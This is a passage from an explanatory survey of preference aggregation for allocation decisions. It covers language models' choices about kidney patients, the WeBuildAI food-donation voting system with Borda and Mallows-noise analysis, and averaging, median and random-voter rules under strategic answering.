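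A survey that leaves out the coin flip also hides whether voters would prefer a lottery. McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons for indecision besides indifference: both patients may seem equally deserving or undeserving, each may be better in some respects, or people may not want to play God. Someone with the last reason may well have a slight preference and still think that nobody should act on it. That opinion is of little use in designing a self-driving car, but a kidney exchange can follow it by breaking ties with a lottery.

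*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on comparisons between kidney patients. The models rarely chose a coin flip. On Freedman and colleagues' 28 pairs, all the models agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patient types, but many gave drinking more weight than age, whereas people on the whole did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient.

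The models were also much more uniform than people. In a set of 14 comparisons, people went against the majority's choice in 17% of their answers, and the models did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs. This compares many people with one model answering repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison, arguing that a hospital would probably query a single model many times. The uniformity would be a particular problem for Bradley–Terry weights. An 83–17 split gives a weight ratio of about 5 to 1, and a 99–1 split gives 99 to 1. Weights learned from a language model's answers would therefore exaggerate the differences between patients, even if the model ranked them as people do.

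Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller language models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy when people had to choose and from 45% to 66% when they could flip a coin. A simple decision tree trained on the same data scored 78% and 64%. After training, the language models started to choose coin flips, but more than 60% of these were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip.

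## Food donations in Pittsburgh: models of stakeholders that vote

A project in Pittsburgh kept a separate model for each voter and had the models vote on every new decision. The kidney exchange system had instead fitted one model to all its respondents, and the 2018 car system had averaged its voters' models into one. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit, sends volunteer drivers to take donated food to organizations such as food pantries. A dispatcher decides which organization gets each donation. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the people involved to build an algorithm that recommends recipients.

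412 Food Rescue wanted the algorithm because a fifth of the recipient organizations were getting 70% of the donations. Nobody had planned this, and Lee and colleagues suggest that dispatchers tended to think of organizations they had used recently. The staff wanted to reach more organizations but worried about longer drives and weren't sure how to balance the two.

### Twenty-three voters who know the work

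By Procaccia's count, the voters were three employees, six donors, eight people from recipient organizations and six volunteers. None had a background in programming. In each comparison, voters chose which of two possible recipients should get a donation. Lee and colleagues treat this choice as the voter's opinion about which option does more good, not as a statement of the voter's own interest.

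Seven features describe each recipient:

- the travel time from the donor
- the number of clients it serves
- the clients' access to fresh food
- the median income of their neighborhood
- the neighborhood's poverty rate
- the weeks since its last donation
- the number of donations it received in the past three months

Lee and colleagues chose these factors because stakeholders had often mentioned them in an earlier study of fair allocation and because reliable data on them existed. They left out addresses and types of organization because these details might suggest the clients' race, gender or age and so bias the answers.

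Voters also saw whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat. The type is the same whichever organization receives the food, so in a weighted sum it adds the same amount to every recipient's score and can't affect the ranking. For voters who cared about the type, Lee and colleagues fitted two models, one for each type. These models were more accurate overall, although each was trained on only about half the answers.

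In the first one-hour session, each voter answered 40 to 50 random comparisons while thinking aloud. Lee and colleagues learned a weight vector from the answers using the Thurstone–Mosteller model from the 2018 system. Thirteen voters later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons. These models therefore had several answers for each weight, unlike those in the car system.

### A learned model or a hand-built one

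Fifteen voters also wrote their own scoring rules. They assigned points to the values of each feature, tried their rules on three to five comparisons and adjusted them. They then answered 50 new comparisons, which Lee and colleagues used to test both models.

Each voter saw the two models as graphs labeled "Model X" and "Model Y" before choosing between them. A researcher went through every comparison on which the two models disagreed with each other or with the voter. Ten voters chose the learned model and five chose the one they had written. Lee and colleagues report the accuracy of both models for 14 of the 15 voters. The table averages these results by group.

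| Group | Voters tested | Learned model | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2 | 92% | 77% |
| Recipient organizations | 5 | 85% | 78% |
| Volunteers | 5 | 77% | 82% |
| Donors | 2 | 82% | 68% |

Across all 14 voters, the learned models were right 83% of the time and the hand-built ones 78%. Individual learned models ranged from 56%, barely better than chance, to 94%. Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the same project, put the accuracy at about 90%. The 14 published results average less than that, reaching only 86% even when counting just the more accurate of each voter's two models.

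Voters did not always choose the more accurate model. A man from a recipient organization chose his hand-built rule, which predicted 76% of his answers to pairwise comparisons, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers. If he was right, accuracy in predicting those answers is the wrong test for his model, because they reflect the judgments he wanted to correct.

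The two methods could also bring out different values in the same person. One employee favored organizations in poor neighborhoods when she wrote rules, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about day-to-day operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because she decided travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A volunteer noticed that her own choices had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones. While writing her rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, and then tried to apply that view consistently in new comparisons.

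For many voters, the learned model was also more recent, because it was trained on answers they gave after writing their rules. This may partly explain its popularity and accuracy.

Several voters preferred medium-sized organizations to both large and small ones, a preference that a weighted sum can't express. Lee and colleagues tried adding squared features to allow for this, but accuracy fell slightly. They kept the weighted sum, which was also the easiest model to explain.

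### How much each group counts

Each model ranks all the organizations that could take a donation, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The stakeholders decided how much each group's rankings should count. All but one thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave the employees 46% of the votes, because the employees run the operation and know the whole system. Nearly all, including the donors, gave donors the least, because donors have no part in the process once the food has left.

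| Group | Voters | Votes out of 100 | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One employee therefore counts as much as five people from recipient organizations or eight donors. In a head-to-head majority vote, three employees who agreed would need the support of only two or three of the other 20 voters. But the employees often disagreed. When they saw one another's models, they found that some favored mid-sized organizations and others large ones, and that they weighted poverty, income and food access differently.

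### Why the voting rule matters again

The theorem that guarantees familiar voting rules will agree in the car system doesn't apply here, because the food system has no summary model. Its 23 rankings can produce cycles or split into opposing groups, so Borda and Copeland can recommend different recipients. Keeping the individual models is practical because there are few of them and a dispatcher can wait for the algorithm, which took five seconds per donation on average.

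Lee and colleagues explained the Borda count to their voters and asked what they thought of it. Five liked that it gave every organization a score, and four said it reflected democratic values. But three found it hard to think of an alternative, and one of them said he was fine with Borda for that reason. This feedback shows that the voters accepted the rule, but not that they preferred it to Copeland's or any other.

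Kahng and colleagues offer a statistical reason to choose Borda. The ballots in such a system are predictions, and some are wrong, so the researchers look for a voting rule that is likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the voters' true rankings.

### Prediction errors as Mallows noise

To study this, Kahng and colleagues need a model of the errors. They assume that each voter i has a true ranking σᵢ* of the alternatives, and that the system predicts a ranking σ with probability

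P(σ) = φᵈ / Z,

where d is the number of pairs that σ and σᵢ* put in opposite orders, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Mallows model. A φ near 0 means almost perfect predictions, and a φ of 1 makes every ranking equally likely.

Researchers usually apply the Mallows model to a group whose members are all trying to find one correct ranking. Kahng and colleagues instead assume that each voter has their own true ranking, so disagreement between voters does not count as error.

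Suppose a voter's true ranking of three recipients is x, y, z, and φ is 0.5. A predicted ranking is half as likely for each additional pair it puts in the wrong order.

| Predicted ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0 | 38.1% |
| x, z, y | 1 | 19.0% |
| y, x, z | 1 | 19.0% |
| y, z, x | 2 | 9.5% |
| z, x, y | 2 | 9.5% |
| z, y, x | 3 | 4.8% |

Adding up the rows with x above y shows that the system gets this pair right with probability 67%. It gets x and z right with probability 76%, because they are further apart in the true ranking. In general, the probability of correctly ordering a voter's first choice and the alternative in place κ is

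β = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1)).

Researchers can use this formula to estimate φ from accuracy on pairwise comparisons only if they know how far apart the compared alternatives usually are. An accuracy of 90% on neighboring alternatives would mean that φ is about 0.11. With 40 alternatives, two chosen at random are about 14 places apart on average, and 90% accuracy on such a pair would mean that φ is about 0.8. Predictions can therefore be right on most random pairs and still often put neighboring alternatives in the wrong order.

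### A majority that the errors reverse

Now suppose that 55% of voters truly rank the recipients x, y, z and the other 45% rank them y, z, x, with φ still at 0.5. A majority prefers x to y. In the first group, x and y are neighbors, so the system keeps x above y for only 67% of these voters. In the second group, y is first and x is last, so the system mistakenly puts x above y for only 24%. The expected share of predicted rankings with x above y is

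0.55 × 0.667 + 0.45 × 0.238 = 0.474.

The predicted votes therefore tend to produce a majority for y. The table compares the true rankings with the average result of the predictions.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer x to y | 55% | 47% |
| Prefer x to z | 55% | 57% |
| Prefer y to z | 100% | 67% |
| Order by majorities | x, y, z | y, x, z |
| Average Borda score of x | 1.10 | 1.04 |
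| Average Borda score of y | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| Average Borda score of z | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Order by Borda | y, x, z | y, x, z |

The reversal becomes more likely with more voters. By a normal approximation, the predicted majority favors y over x about 68% of the time with 100 voters and 96% of the time with 1,000. In this example, the errors tend to reverse the result when x's true majority is smaller than about 61%.

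Kahng and colleagues prove that this can happen at any noise level and with any number of alternatives from three up. With enough voters, there is always a profile in which the true majorities give a clear order by wide margins, but the predicted majorities almost certainly give a different one. The result covers every rule that follows the majority order whenever the majorities form no cycle, including the Copeland, Kemeny and Schulze rules.

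### What the Borda count preserves

Borda does better in the example because the errors shrink the gaps between scores evenly. On a true ballot, the three places earn 2, 1 and 0 points. On a predicted ballot, the same alternatives earn 1.43, 1 and 0.57 points on average, so the gap between neighboring places shrinks from 1 point to 0.43 for every voter. With three alternatives, the expected Borda order therefore matches the true one whatever the voters' rankings. With four alternatives, the gaps are slightly unequal, about 0.50, 0.52 and 0.50, so two alternatives with nearly the same score could change places.

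For larger numbers of alternatives, Kahng and colleagues prove that Borda is unlikely to reverse two alternatives with a clear gap between their scores. Suppose the system correctly orders a voter's first choice and the alternative in place κ with probability β, where β > 1/2. For any ε > 0, there is a constant T that depends only on β and ε and has the following property. If x's average true Borda score exceeds y's by at least 2Tκ log κ, then x stays ahead of y in the predicted vote with probability at least 1 − εⁿ, where n is the number of voters. For ε below one, the chance of a reversal shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

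Borda gives the same answer here from the predicted rankings as from the true ones, but that answer may differ from the majority's. In the example, it picks y both times, although 55% of voters prefer x. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would say that Borda is wrong both times. A majority rule would pick x if the voters ranked the recipients themselves, but it usually picks y from the predictions as well. The theorem is a reason to use Borda for someone who already accepts its answer on true ballots, but Borda's followers and Condorcet's disagree about whether to accept that answer.

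The theorem is also of little use for small elections. With 100 voters and a φ of 0.8, the bound in the proof becomes useful only when average scores differ by about 60 points, but with 40 alternatives they can differ by at most 39. Kahng and colleagues therefore ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. In some simulations, all the voters' true rankings were scattered around one shared ranking, while in others some voters' rankings were scattered around its reverse. They then added Mallows noise to each voter's ranking and measured how often the Borda count reversed a pair of alternatives.

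When voters shared one underlying ranking, Borda made no errors for φ up to 0.3, and its error rate stayed below 1% at 0.4. At 0.8, alternatives with almost equal scores swapped places about 40% of the time. In every setting, the error rate fell quickly as the true gap widened. Kahng and colleagues did not run this test on Copeland's or any other rule, so the simulations show that Borda is usually robust to errors of this kind, but not how much better it is than other rules.

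The food system differs from these simulations in two ways that make errors more harmful. The theorem assumes the same noise for every voter, but the accuracy of the learned models ranged from 56% to 94%. Three employees also hold 46% of the votes, so random errors cancel only about as well as they would among 12 equal voters.

The Mallows model also draws each voter's errors independently. But the weighted sums that model voters who prefer medium-sized organizations will misplace the same organizations in similar ways, so these errors don't cancel. The dispatcher provides some protection, since the tool shows them the top 12 recipients and a swap between the third and fourth matters little.

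### Checking the collective result

Lee and colleagues tested how well each model predicts its voter, and Kahng and colleagues studied how errors might affect a vote. Neither group compared the models' vote on a sample of donations with a vote in which the voters ranked the real recipients themselves. That comparison would directly measure whether the system decides as its voters would, and it would be feasible with 23 voters and a dozen recipients per donation.

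Research on online consultations suggests that accuracy in predicting individual votes is a poor substitute for this test. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, thousands of people submit proposals and vote for or against other people's proposals. Nobody can read them all, so the platforms use models to predict the missing votes. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, compared several kinds of predictor on 14 consultations. They hid 15% of the votes for testing and measured both accuracy and how the predictions affected the overall picture of participants' opinions.

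They illustrate the problem with a predictor that gets 75% of the hidden votes right but lowers the approval of a popular proposal from 80% to 40%. Accuracy averages over all the votes, so it doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one proposal or one group of people.

Errors can also pile up because a predictor has to choose between yes and no. Suppose that 60% of people support a proposal and nothing in their other votes shows who they are. The most accurate prediction is that everyone supports it, which is right 60% of the time but puts approval at 100%. Assigning support at random to 60% of people would keep the approval rate roughly correct, but would be right only 52% of the time. Adding up predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes would avoid this distortion if the probabilities were accurate. The food system similarly reduces each model to a single ranking before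 the vote.

Lequeu and colleagues use three main measures of the collective picture:

- The first is the share of proposals whose approval rate, after the missing votes are filled in, stays within the 95% confidence interval calculated from the observed votes.
- For each proposal, they also find the group of participants whose approval rate changes the most, and average these largest changes over the proposals.
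- The last compares clusters of people who vote alike before and after the missing votes are filled in.

Balanced accuracy, which gives approvals and rejections equal weight, explained little of the variation in the three measures: 5% for approval rates, 13% for changes within political groups and 14% for clusters. The most accurate predictor, a neural network that treats the votes as links in a graph, ranked fifth on approval rates and clusters and sixth on changes within political groups. No predictor kept more than 95% of approval rates within their intervals in any consultation. The largest change within a political group averaged 21.7 percentage points for the predictor that did best on that measure.

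That last figure may overstate the problem. Only three of the consultations recorded participants' age, gender or politics. In two of those three, a proposal received about six votes on average, and about one of the six was in the hidden test set. With so few votes, a single wrong prediction can change a group's approval rate a lot. The approval rates and the clusters don't depend on these small groups, and they hardly improved when the predictors had more votes from each participant. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that several of the faults come from the methods rather than a shortage of data.

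These consultations differ from the food project, where each voter answered far more questions per model weight and ranked recipients instead of approving proposals. The choice of predictor could still matter in Pittsburgh, because two sets of models with the same 83% accuracy might result in food going to different places if one set's errors mostly affected small organizations.

### The test on past donations

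Lee and colleagues ran the voting algorithm on 1,760 donations that 412 Food Rescue had handled between March and August 2018, and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The dispatchers had sent donations to 277 of the 380 possible recipients. The Gini index in the table measures how unequally donations are distributed, from 0 if every organization gets the same number to 100 if one organization gets them all.

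| | Dispatchers | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the half of organizations that got the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipients' area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipients' area | $42,255 | $40,275 |

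The algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poorer areas and slightly shortened the typical trip. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so an even spread is easy to achieve without voting. The algorithm achieved much of that evenness without longer drives, which is more impressive.

Part of the algorithm's advantage may come from how the simulation handled refusals. It excluded organizations that were closed or did not accept the type of food, but it did not account for organizations that would turn a donation down for other reasons. The dispatchers' recorded choices were all organizations that had agreed to take the donation.

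Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and with random choice. A simple formula that favors nearby organizations and those that have waited longest might have done just as well. The test therefore shows that the collective model improved on the dispatchers' habits, but not how much of the improvement came from letting stakeholders vote.

### What the voters thought

The case for the project depends on legitimacy as well as results, so Lee and colleagues interviewed the voters throughout. All of them said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the organization seem fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". Eight voters came to see 412 Food Rescue more favorably or sympathetically, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were.

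The models also corrected employees' mistaken belief that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the people who complain. The correction came from looking at the models and did not depend on any vote.

Showing people the models could also reduce trust. One volunteer cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and saw that the employees gave these factors little weight. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed to it, but she trusted the organization less. She also wondered whether the other voters had put as much thought into their models as she had.

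Almost all the voters wanted a dispatcher to make the final decision. The tool shows the dispatcher each recommended organization's Borda score, its average rank among each group of voters and the features on which it stands out. A dispatcher may also know things that the features don't include. One employee gave the example of an organization that loves peaches and makes pies with them.

The people who gave these opinions had spent several hours with the researchers, and one donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. People who only hear that an algorithm includes stakeholders' votes might react differently. The people who eat the donated food did not vote. Recipient organizations often had no reliable way to contact these clients, and Lee and colleagues hoped to include them later.

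Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, object to the general approach of designing algorithms around collected preferences. Their example is software that assigns students to schools. They argue that satisfying individual preferences over limited resources may hold back social and distributive justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part.

The objection applies only partly to the food project, because its voters judged what would be good for the community and could write their own rules. But they could only say how to divide the donations that arrived. A voter who thought that 412 Food Rescue should find more drivers, or that a feature was missing from the list, could not express either view in a model.

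### What became of the tool

Lee and colleagues built their interface into the software that 412 Food Rescue already used and tested it with the voters on a researcher's laptop. They said their next step was to use it in the field. In the same year, Kahng and colleagues wrote that they were using the Borda count in their "implemented virtual-democracy-based system", but they reported no results from live donations.

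Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now use a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, from July 2024, describes Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the platform that 412 Food Rescue shares with similar organizations. Food Rescue Hero traces the feature to research with Lee and Jonathan Lynn at Carnegie Mellon University. It removes nonprofits that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are near the donor or have gone a long time without a donation. The dispatcher still chooses which nonprofit gets the food.

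Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention voting or models of stakeholders, so that part of the project appears to have been dropped. The ranked list remains, as do the two main features that the employees' models had given the most weight, distance and time since the last donation. The new ranking is thus close to what the employees alone would have chosen. It doesn't use data on food insecurity in the recipients' areas, because that data is patchy across the cities the platform serves. All the groups of voters had wanted to favor areas with more poverty and less access to food.

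No published source explains why the voting disappeared. One likely reason is that a platform serving many cities would need to recruit voters in each, train models of them, and update the models as people and opinions change, while a fixed formula requires none of this. 412 Food Rescue seems willing to use research software in general, since it has adopted *RescueLens*, which uses a language model to sort volunteers' feedback and suggest which donors and recipients to follow up with.

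The simpler tool seems to have made the distribution more even. Food Rescue Hero's *2024*, a review of that year's updates, reports that more food was going to nonprofits that had previously received little. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, who works for Food Rescue Hero, adds that sites in the lowest quarter for rescues received now get twice as many as they did at the launch. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because sites selected for an unusually low count tend to move back toward the average. Ridge does not compare these results with those of organizations that did not use the tool.

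Alexandros Psomas, one of the WeBuildAI researchers, later helped build a food donation system that does not use voting. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a platform for truck drivers in Indiana whose loads a buyer has rejected. It went into use in April 2024. The algorithm compares the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point with the one nearest to the destination and picks whichever has received less food per person in need. If that food bank declines, the platform tries another, and after five refusals a person takes over.

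Mertzanidis and colleagues proved guarantees for this rule that nobody has proved for the Pittsburgh vote. No driver travels more than three times the length of the shortest route that passes a food bank. If drivers' starting points and destinations roughly follow the distribution of people in need, each food bank ends up with nearly the same amount of food per person after enough donations. They also proved that a rule with a limit below three cannot offer any meaningful guarantee of fairness. In simulations for Indiana, drivers traveled on average 12% farther than their shortest route. The proofs depend on a definition of fairness that the researchers chose, which is an equal value of food for each person in need. The Pittsburgh voters disagreed about how to weigh need against distance, and their models were meant to settle that question.

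## Minorities and strategic answers when weights are averaged

The stakeholders in Pittsburgh decided how many votes each group should have. The 2018 car system has no such step, and every voter's weights count equally in the average. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that under this kind of averaging, a group with 30% of the voters has less than 30% of the influence when everyone answers honestly, and may have none when people tailor their answers to the averaging rule.

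### The angle between two groups

Feffer and colleagues simplify the population to two groups, a majority and a minority that makes up a share α of the voters. Everyone in the majority has the weight vector β₁, and everyone in the minority has β₂. Both vectors have length one, so they differ only in direction, that is, in how much each feature counts relative to the others.

A group with weights β prefers alternative x to alternative y when β·(x − y) is positive, so its choice depends only on the direction of x − y. Feffer and colleagues assume that all directions are equally likely.

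How often the groups agree then depends only on the angle φ between their vectors. Picture the flat plane that contains both vectors. Any part of x − y that sticks out of this plane affects neither group's choice. A line at right angles to β₁ splits the plane into a half where the majority prefers x and a half where it prefers y. A line at right angles to β₂ does the same for the minority. The two lines cross at the angle φ and form two opposite wedges, each φ degrees wide, in which the groups disagree. The wedges take up 2φ of the 360 degrees, so

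share of dilemmas in dispute = 2φ/360 = φ/180.

Groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart disagree about half of all dilemmas. Groups with opposite vectors disagree about all of them.

### What an honest minority wins

If everyone answers honestly, the summary model has the weights (1 − α)β₁ + αβ₂. This vector lies between the two groups' vectors, at some angle ψ from the majority's. Whenever it goes against the majority, it sides with the minority, so the minority wins ψ/φ of the disputed cases. Trigonometry gives

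tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

For a 30% minority at 90 degrees, tan ψ is 0.3/0.7, so ψ is about 23 degrees. The minority therefore wins 23/90 of the disputes, or 26%.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes won by a 10% minority | By a 30% minority | By a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 9% | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
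| 150° | 83% | 2% | 13% | 26% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups' weights diverge and they disagree more. When the two groups' weight vectors point in opposite directions, the minority's weights shorten the average vector without changing its direction, so the minority wins nothing.

A direct vote on each dilemma would treat the minority worse than honest averaging does, because the majority would win every dispute at every angle. "Tyranny of the majority" therefore describes majority voting better than it describes honest averaging.

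Averaging weights lets a minority win some disputes because the result depends on how large a gap each group sees between the two alternatives' scores. Suppose the majority cares only about how many people die, and the minority only about how many of the dead were crossing on red. Their weights for these two features are (−1, 0) and (0, +1). If the minority is 30% of the group, the average is (−0.7, +0.3), and the car chooses the alternative with the higher score under those weights. If it must kill either three people crossing on red or two crossing on green, the scores are −1.2 and −1.4, so it kills the three, as the minority prefers. If the choice is between two people on red and one on green, the scores are −0.8 and −0.7, so it kills the one, as the majority prefers. In general, when the two groups disagree, this minority wins if the gap under its own weights is more than 7/3 times the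 gap under the majority's.

A designer who looked at all decisions instead of only the disputed ones would see a better result for the minority. At 60 degrees, 76% of the car's decisions match the 30% minority's preferences, but the groups agreed on most of those anyway. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) reran the two-group case in *The End Justifies the Mean* and point out that counting such agreement makes any reasonable rule look fairer than it is.

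### When groups choose their answers for effect

Feffer and colleagues then treat the survey as a game. Each group may report any unit-length weight vector, whether or not it reflects its true preferences, and wants as many decisions as possible to match those preferences.

If only the minority answers strategically, it gains. The majority contributes a vector of length 0.7 to the average, and a 30% minority can add a vector of length 0.3 in any direction. The minority can turn the average at most about 25 degrees away from the majority's vector (the angle whose sine is 0.3/0.7), by reporting a vector about 115 degrees from the majority's. A minority whose true vector is 60 degrees away therefore does best to exaggerate its differences, which raises the share of disputes it wins from 28% to 42%. A minority that is 150 degrees away does best to understate its differences, which raises its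 share from 13% to 17%.

Whatever the minority reports, the majority can counter it by choosing a report that makes the average point exactly along the majority's true vector. This is possible because the majority has more weight in the average. In the example with deaths and red lights, it reports about (−0.90, −0.43), pretending to object to the deaths of people crossing on red. The minority's honest (0, +1) then cancels the false part, since 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 is about zero, and the average counts only deaths.

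A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of non-random reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. Because the majority can always get its ideal average, it must have that average in any equilibrium. The majority therefore wins every dispute, just as it would in a direct vote, and the minority loses what averaging honest reports would have given it. The reports in the example, (−0.90, −0.43) and (0, +1), are an equilibrium in which only the majority lies.

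Feffer and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists exactly when

φ < 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)).

The limit is about 174 degrees for a 10% minority, 155 for a 30% minority and 125 for a 45% minority, so equilibrium fails when the groups are nearly opposed and close in size.

When the minority's true vector is nearly opposite the majority's, neither group can settle on an answer, because the minority gains by pulling the average either left or right. Suppose the true vectors are 160 degrees apart and the majority leans 25 degrees to the left to offset a pull to the right. The shorter way round from the majority's reported vector to the minority's true vector is now on the left, so the minority pulls left instead. The majority then has to lean right, and the minority switches again. The result depends on which group changes its answer last.

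### How far the assumptions hold

The shortfall for honest minorities depends on the vectors having equal lengths, which the 2018 system does not require. When the vectors are 90 degrees apart, a 30% minority would win 45% of the disputes if its vector were twice as long as the majority's, and 13% if it were half as long.

Unlimited lengths also make manipulation easier. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues note in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) that one voter who can report any vector can move an average wherever they like. Among 1.3 million voters, one voter would need a personal weight of about 130,000 to change an averaged weight by 0.1. Visitors to the Moral Machine can't type in a weight, but they can inflate one by always answering consistently, unless the system caps weights, as Wang and colleagues do.

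The feature differences in real dilemmas also aren't spread evenly across all directions. The minority that cares about red lights wins a dispute only when the two options differ on its feature by more than 7/3 times as much as they differ on the majority's. If the options always differed by exactly one on both features, the minority would never win.

Feffer and colleagues assume uniform groups to simplify the analysis, but they expect the problem to remain when members of a group differ. How serious it is depends on the angles between real people's weights. In the Moral Machine data that Baharav and colleagues use, the average angle between two voters is 21 degrees and the largest is 54. Averaging is nearly proportional at these angles. But the data has 137 voters with 24 weights each, so the voters appear to be the country models described earlier, and individuals may differ more. *Algorithmic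 Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reports that individual respondents' preferences do differ in direction. In the kidney and food donation data, Baharav and colleagues find average angles of about 60 degrees, though some of that is probably noise in the fitted weights.

The strategic results need stronger assumptions. Real voters answer comparisons instead of reporting weights, but they could still answer as if they held false weights. Across a large group, the noise from having only 13 answers per person would mostly cancel. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group wouldn't have to coordinate if each knew the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Few survey respondents know either. One person's answers also have almost no effect on an average over 1.3 million voters, so manipulation seems more likely to come from an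 organized campaign than from people acting alone.

The people whose answers trained the 2018 system could not have planned around the averaging rule, because Noothigattu and colleagues had not yet published it. Their answers were also not going to control any car, so the case where people answer honestly is the relevant one for that data. The equilibrium is a warning for future surveys that tell respondents their answers will set policy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the people who supply comparisons as strategic once they understand how a system combines them. The Pittsburgh voters were closer to that position because they knew how the Borda count would combine their models. Feffer and colleagues note that replacing the average with the Borda count does not necessarily remove the incentive to vote strategically.

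### Replacing the average with a median

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by answering dishonestly. The best-known way to approach this with numbers is to take the median, because an extreme answer then moves the result no more than a moderate one on the same side of the median.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it is strategyproof for individuals, though not for groups that collude. The median doesn't help the minority in Feffer and colleagues' model. A majority with 70% of the voters sets the middle value of every weight, so it wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

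Taking the median of each weight separately can also produce a result that suits nobody. If three voters each give a weight of 1 to a different feature and 0 to the other two, the median of every weight is 0, so the car has no preference between any two alternatives.

The proof that individuals can't gain by misreporting assumes that voters want the final weights to be as close as possible to their own. But a voter who cares about a car's decisions wants the final weights to be in the same proportion as their own. Suppose a voter's true weights for two features are (1, 1), and the other two voters report (2, 0) and (3, 3). If the voter reports honestly, the medians are (2, 1). If the voter reports (1, 2) instead, the medians are (2, 2), which rank all alternatives exactly as the voter does. The voter can therefore gain by misreporting, so the coordinate-wise median is not strategyproof for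 a system like the 2018 one.

The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the voters' vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare it to a point that every voter pulls with the same force, however far away the voter is. A minority of voters can't move it arbitrarily far, even by colluding. But in the two-group model, the 70% pulling towards the majority's vector overpower the other 30%, so the majority again wins every dispute.

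Voters can still gain by lying under the geometric median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in general, there is no limit on how much closer a voter can bring the result to their own weights by lying. There is a limit if the population is large enough and the other voters' weights are drawn independently from a reasonably smooth distribution. The limit is looser when opinion is spread mainly along one dimension and the voter cares a great deal about that dimension. Strategic voters also gain by shifting their reported weights toward the most polarized dimension, which makes opinion look more polarized and gives other voters more reason to do the same. This is a problem for moral surveys, because people may well care most about the features that divide them.

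### Following one voter at random

In Feffer and colleagues' model, drawing one voter at random and following that person's weights solves both problems. A voter's answers matter only if that voter is drawn, and then honest answers serve the voter best. A 30% minority wins 30% of the disputes on average, whatever the angle. *Algorithmic Impact* adds that answering honestly is still best for people who don't know their chance of being picked, as long as their answers can't change it.

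The rule has had few advocates. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier complaints that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn, and the view of the economist Richard Zeckhauser that it may not suit "momentous social decisions". A single draw could put every car under the control of someone with very unusual values. Drawing a new voter for each dilemma avoids that, but two cars in identical situations might then kill different people. According to *Algorithmic Impact*, the two versions have the same expected effect on every voter's welfare. (Rules that share out decisions over time can also give a minority its due, without a lottery.)

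A random draw also ignores strength of preference. Suppose 90 of 100 voters prefer a to b by 0.1 points, and the other ten prefer b by 5 points. On average b leads by 0.41 points, but a randomly drawn voter has a 90% chance of choosing a. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that this can lose almost all of the achievable average benefit. The loss was limited in its four real datasets because small groups with intense preferences rarely faced large groups with weak ones. The datasets cover kidneys, food donations, the Moral Machine and answers from language models. These comparisons of benefit assume that a point means the same for everyone.

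A designer can get the effects of a lottery without picking a voter at random. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train language models on human comparisons, pools everyone's answers and fits one model. *Algorithmic Impact* shows that if this model then chooses at random according to its own predicted probabilities, it benefits each person as much on average as asking a random respondent each time, provided the training questions resemble the ones that come up later. A car that always takes the higher-scoring alternative loses this property, because an alternative with a predicted 70% majority then wins every time.

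### Making honesty the best policy

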